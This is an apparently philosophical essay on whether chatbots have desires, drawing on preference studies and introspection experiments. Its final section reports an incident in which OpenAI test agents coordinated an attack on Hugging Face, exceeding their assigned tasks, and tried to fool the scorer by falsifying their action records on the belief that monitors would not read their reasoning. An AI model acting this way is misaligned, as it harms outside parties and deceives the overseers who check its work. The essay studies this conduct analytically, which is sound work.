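It is hard to test whether the network has an aim of its own. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to play a rude shopkeeper, and it writes "I want you to leave". The shopkeeper's wish disappears when the game ends, which suggests that it belonged to the character. This doesn't rule out an aim of the network's own, because a network that wanted to help its users would also play the shopkeeper well when asked. Better evidence for such an aim would be a tendency that served none of the network's characters. If the shopkeeper, a pirate and the Assistant all found excuses to prolong the conversation, the aim would probably be the network's.

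Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers who explain a model's deceptive behaviour as "role-play" use the term in different and possibly contradictory ways. Someone who says that a model lied only because it was role-playing might mean that nothing in the system intended to deceive anyone, or that the system had taken on a deceiver's intentions.

*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views of how a language model relates to the character it presents. Realists think the model has the character's mental states, simulationists think it simulates the character, and fictionalists think the character is a piece of fiction that the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism about the Assistant, arguing in part that realism can't explain how training would produce the mental states. If fictionalism is right, "I want to help you" is true only in the way that "Sherlock Holmes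 lives in Baker Street" is true. But Butlin's account of delayed rewards describes at least one way training might produce a goal, so this argument against realism isn't decisive.

### The desires that make best sense of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known version of this view.

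Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this idea to solve a puzzle about meaning. If a language model is like a library or a photocopier, it only passes on what people have written, though even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from older text. But a model sometimes invents a name for something new, and that name has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. An interpretationist can say that the model refers to the new thing because it intends to, as a librarian might. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this view doesn't require consciousness or even intelligence, and that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

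In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots. They assign beliefs and desires to each conversation separately, rather than one set to the whole network. The same network may be acting as a tutor that wants a pupil to work out the answer in one conversation and, at the same moment, as a clerk that wants to supply it in another. On this view the tutor and the clerk are different agents, so their desires need not agree.

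Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, consider a more favourable case, the language agent, a program that combines a language model with stored memories and plans. Their main examples are the residents of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file of sentences about its observations and goals, and the program feeds the relevant ones to the language model to plan the resident's day. One resident's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That resident went round the town inviting every other resident and asking what activities they would like, and the party gradually took shape. Without the goal, little would connect these conversations.

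Several theories of desire agree about this agent. Interpretationists can point to the explanation of its behaviour. Dispositionalists, who hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, can point to the invitations. Representationalists require an internal state with the right content and the right effects, and the agent has an English sentence with both. The program uses this sentence to produce the plan, so it is more than a report. If someone had deleted it before the agent made its plans, there would presumably have been no party.

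The tax chatbot's "I want to help you" may have no such role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language models without memories and plans have desires stable enough to make them agents. Goldstein and Levinstein looked for firm dispositions to act in models like ChatGPT and found the evidence inconclusive.

### Thermometers, puppets and rival readings

Interpretationism seems to ascribe purposes to too many things. We could say that a thermometer wants its reading to match the air temperature, which would seem to explain every reading. The usual reply, which Dennett gave about the lectern, is that the ascription must add predictive power. It adds none here, because the expansion of the liquid already predicts each reading.

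The reply is less decisive for a chatbot. Nobody could predict its advice on the tax form by tracing billions of weights, so "it wants to help" is far more useful for prediction than the physical description. But we could predict much the same advice by treating the chatbot as an artefact that its makers trained to write what a helpful assistant would write.

The chatbot's behavior also fits rival desires, such as to help the user, to please the user, or just to continue the text plausibly. The last explains very little until we say what text would be plausible here, and to do that we have to describe the helpful assistant again. Helping and pleasing are real rivals, and we can separate them with a case where they lead to different behavior, as researchers did with the coin and the end of the level. Suppose the user is delighted with a refund that rests on a mistake in the form. A chatbot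 that wants to help should point out the mistake, while one that wants to please should keep quiet. If the chatbot behaves differently from one conversation to the next, an interpretationist can attribute different desires to different conversations or say, like Dennett, that there is no further fact about what the chatbot wants.

Puppets raise another difficulty, since a skilful puppeteer can make a marionette behave as though it had any desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a thing lacks a mind of its own if explaining each of its actions involves someone else's thoughts about that action. They use this test to exclude companies and characters in novels. If Microsoft sues Google, for example, a lawyer has to file the papers, and does so because of beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

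The telephone recording fails this test because somebody at the company chose its exact words. The chatbot passes as far as the developer is concerned, because nobody there had any thoughts about this user or this tax form. Whether the Assistant is a puppet of the *network* depends on how literally we compare the network to an author. If the network has thoughts about what the Assistant should say next, the Assistant is like a character in a novel and has no desires of its own, which favours attributing the purpose to the network. If the network just produces the words, there is no puppeteer, and the Assistant can count as an agent in its own right.

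### Meaning by design

The case that a chatbot's words report nobody's purpose begins with the claim that the words don't mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that meaning requires a purpose but argues that the designers supply it. Its author, Samuel, shares an email account with a son of the same name. When the bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to whichever of them is the customer, although nobody had either in mind when the message went out. The customer meant himself when he filled in a form, and the bank set up its system to preserve that connection. Similarly, designers built ChatGPT to give true answers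 to questions, so its sentences can be true or false, as a thermostat's temperature reading can.

The paper rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's suggestion that a model picks up names as people do, through the kind of chain Saul Kripke described, in which speakers pass a name along from the person or thing it names. It argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, so what the writers meant by a name plays no part. That conclusion is hasty, because what the writers meant helps explain why the words follow one another as they do. The paper itself accepts that an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT, with no human writing in its past, would not be telling anyone the truth.

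The design view gives the developer a large part in determining what the chatbot's words mean, but it doesn't show that the wish to help is the developer's. Even if the designers' intentions give "I want to help you" its meaning, the sentence is true only if whatever "I" refers to wants to help. A company can build a device that displays "I am happy to see you" without making the device or anyone else happy.

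### What models choose and what they work for

One way to find out what a model wants is to give it choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then looked for utilities that would account for the answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, the method treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is:

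*P(A over B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))*

Here Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Suppose every σ is 1, A's utility is one unit higher than B's, and B's is one unit higher than C's. The model should then choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. If it chose A over C only half the time, these utilities would be wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

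Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025) found that models' stated preferences were unstable when the format of the questions changed. Consistent answers within one format may therefore reflect the format as much as the model.

People's preferences also affect how hard they work. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment that tested whether the same is true of seven models. The researchers first repeated the forced choices and found coherent preferences in every model. Most were unsurprising, such as saving elephants before cockroaches, but the models also ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

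The researchers then asked each model to enter writing competitions. If its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own preferences, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged the entries. No model wrote reliably better on any task when it was competing for an outcome it preferred, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the writing either.

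The models could do better, because telling them to try harder worked on all four tasks. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges preferred:

| Change to the prompt | Features that moved the preferred way |
|---|---|
| An appeal to try harder | 88.1% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 66.1% |
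| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 52.5% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.7% |

About half would move that way by chance. One reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes, such as research into ethnically targeted weapons, made the writing worse in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

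*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the paper on this experiment, concludes that forced choices don't reveal desires of the kind that motivate animals. This is fair about the pandas, but it isn't evidence against a wish to help the user. A conscientious ghostwriter would work equally hard for every sponsor and still respond to a client who asked for something special. The models behaved rather like this, except that they did poorer work for harmful causes.

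*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result. Models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and their ratings correlated strongly with both effort and performance. This is compatible with the competition result, because this study compared different tasks, while the competition kept the task the same and changed only the stakes. A model that calls a task motivating may just be predicting that it will do the task well.

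### Planting a thought

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model's words report its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Sometimes it reported one related to loudness or shouting before the concept had affected anything else it wrote. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time.

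The report changed when Lindsey changed the model's state, which is evidence against the view that such reports only ever imitate how people talk about their minds. But a model that fails to report four out of five planted concepts is unreliable at describing its own states, and a passing concept is much simpler than a lasting desire.

In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for choosing it. Its claim to have intended the word depended on an internal state, but Lindsey had put that state there. A causal link between a state and a report therefore doesn't show whose purpose the report describes.

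### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

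The attack fits both readings, but they differ over what the agents should do once they have the answers. Within hours of starting to share messages, the agents could produce the answer to any of their tasks, so they had little reason to steal it. They kept looking for ways to fool the scorer because they believed it would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had reached the answer by a forbidden route. Some even warned newcomers not to look at the answer because seeing it would "poison" their record, which is very odd behaviour for an agent whose aim is to get answers.

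Many of the agents were also confident that their task was impossible. They may well have been right, since ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, though this is weaker evidence because many runs ended at about the same time.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included the check they feared, and the answers they already had would have passed. This supports ascribing beliefs to them as well as desires, because OpenAI's actual scoring can't explain why they didn't submit those answers. The mistake was reasonable, since the published version of ExploitGym does penalise answers that an agent first sees by an unintended route, as a reader pointed out in the online discussion of *Brief independent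 investigation of agents’ behavior*.

Much of METR's evidence comes from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Words that a model doesn't expect anyone to grade are better evidence of its aims than words meant to satisfy a user, such as "I want to help you". The agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. METR isn't sure why they assumed this, but one possibility it mentions is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. The warnings about poisoned records are even better evidence of the agents' aims, because they are something the agents did.

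METR could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so it could not test its conclusion by changing the scoring rules and seeing whether the agents behaved differently, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the agents, and METR found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. Readers also objected that OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public material from the report.

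Even if METR is right about the scorer, this was only a means to something else. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, and the agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A wish to pass their own tests explains why many agents took part, but not why some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR thinks that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which others may have treated as instructions, but the agents didn't simply do what it told them, since at least one refused to take part in the attack because it was malicious.

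Most of the agents ran on the same network, but some coordinated, some volunteered for risky experiments and some warned others away from the answers. Goldstein and Lederman's approach fits these differences well because it lets each run have its own aims. The inclination to help peers is harder to assign to a single run, because it appeared in hundreds of them. It may belong to the network, or to a character that the network portrayed in all of them.
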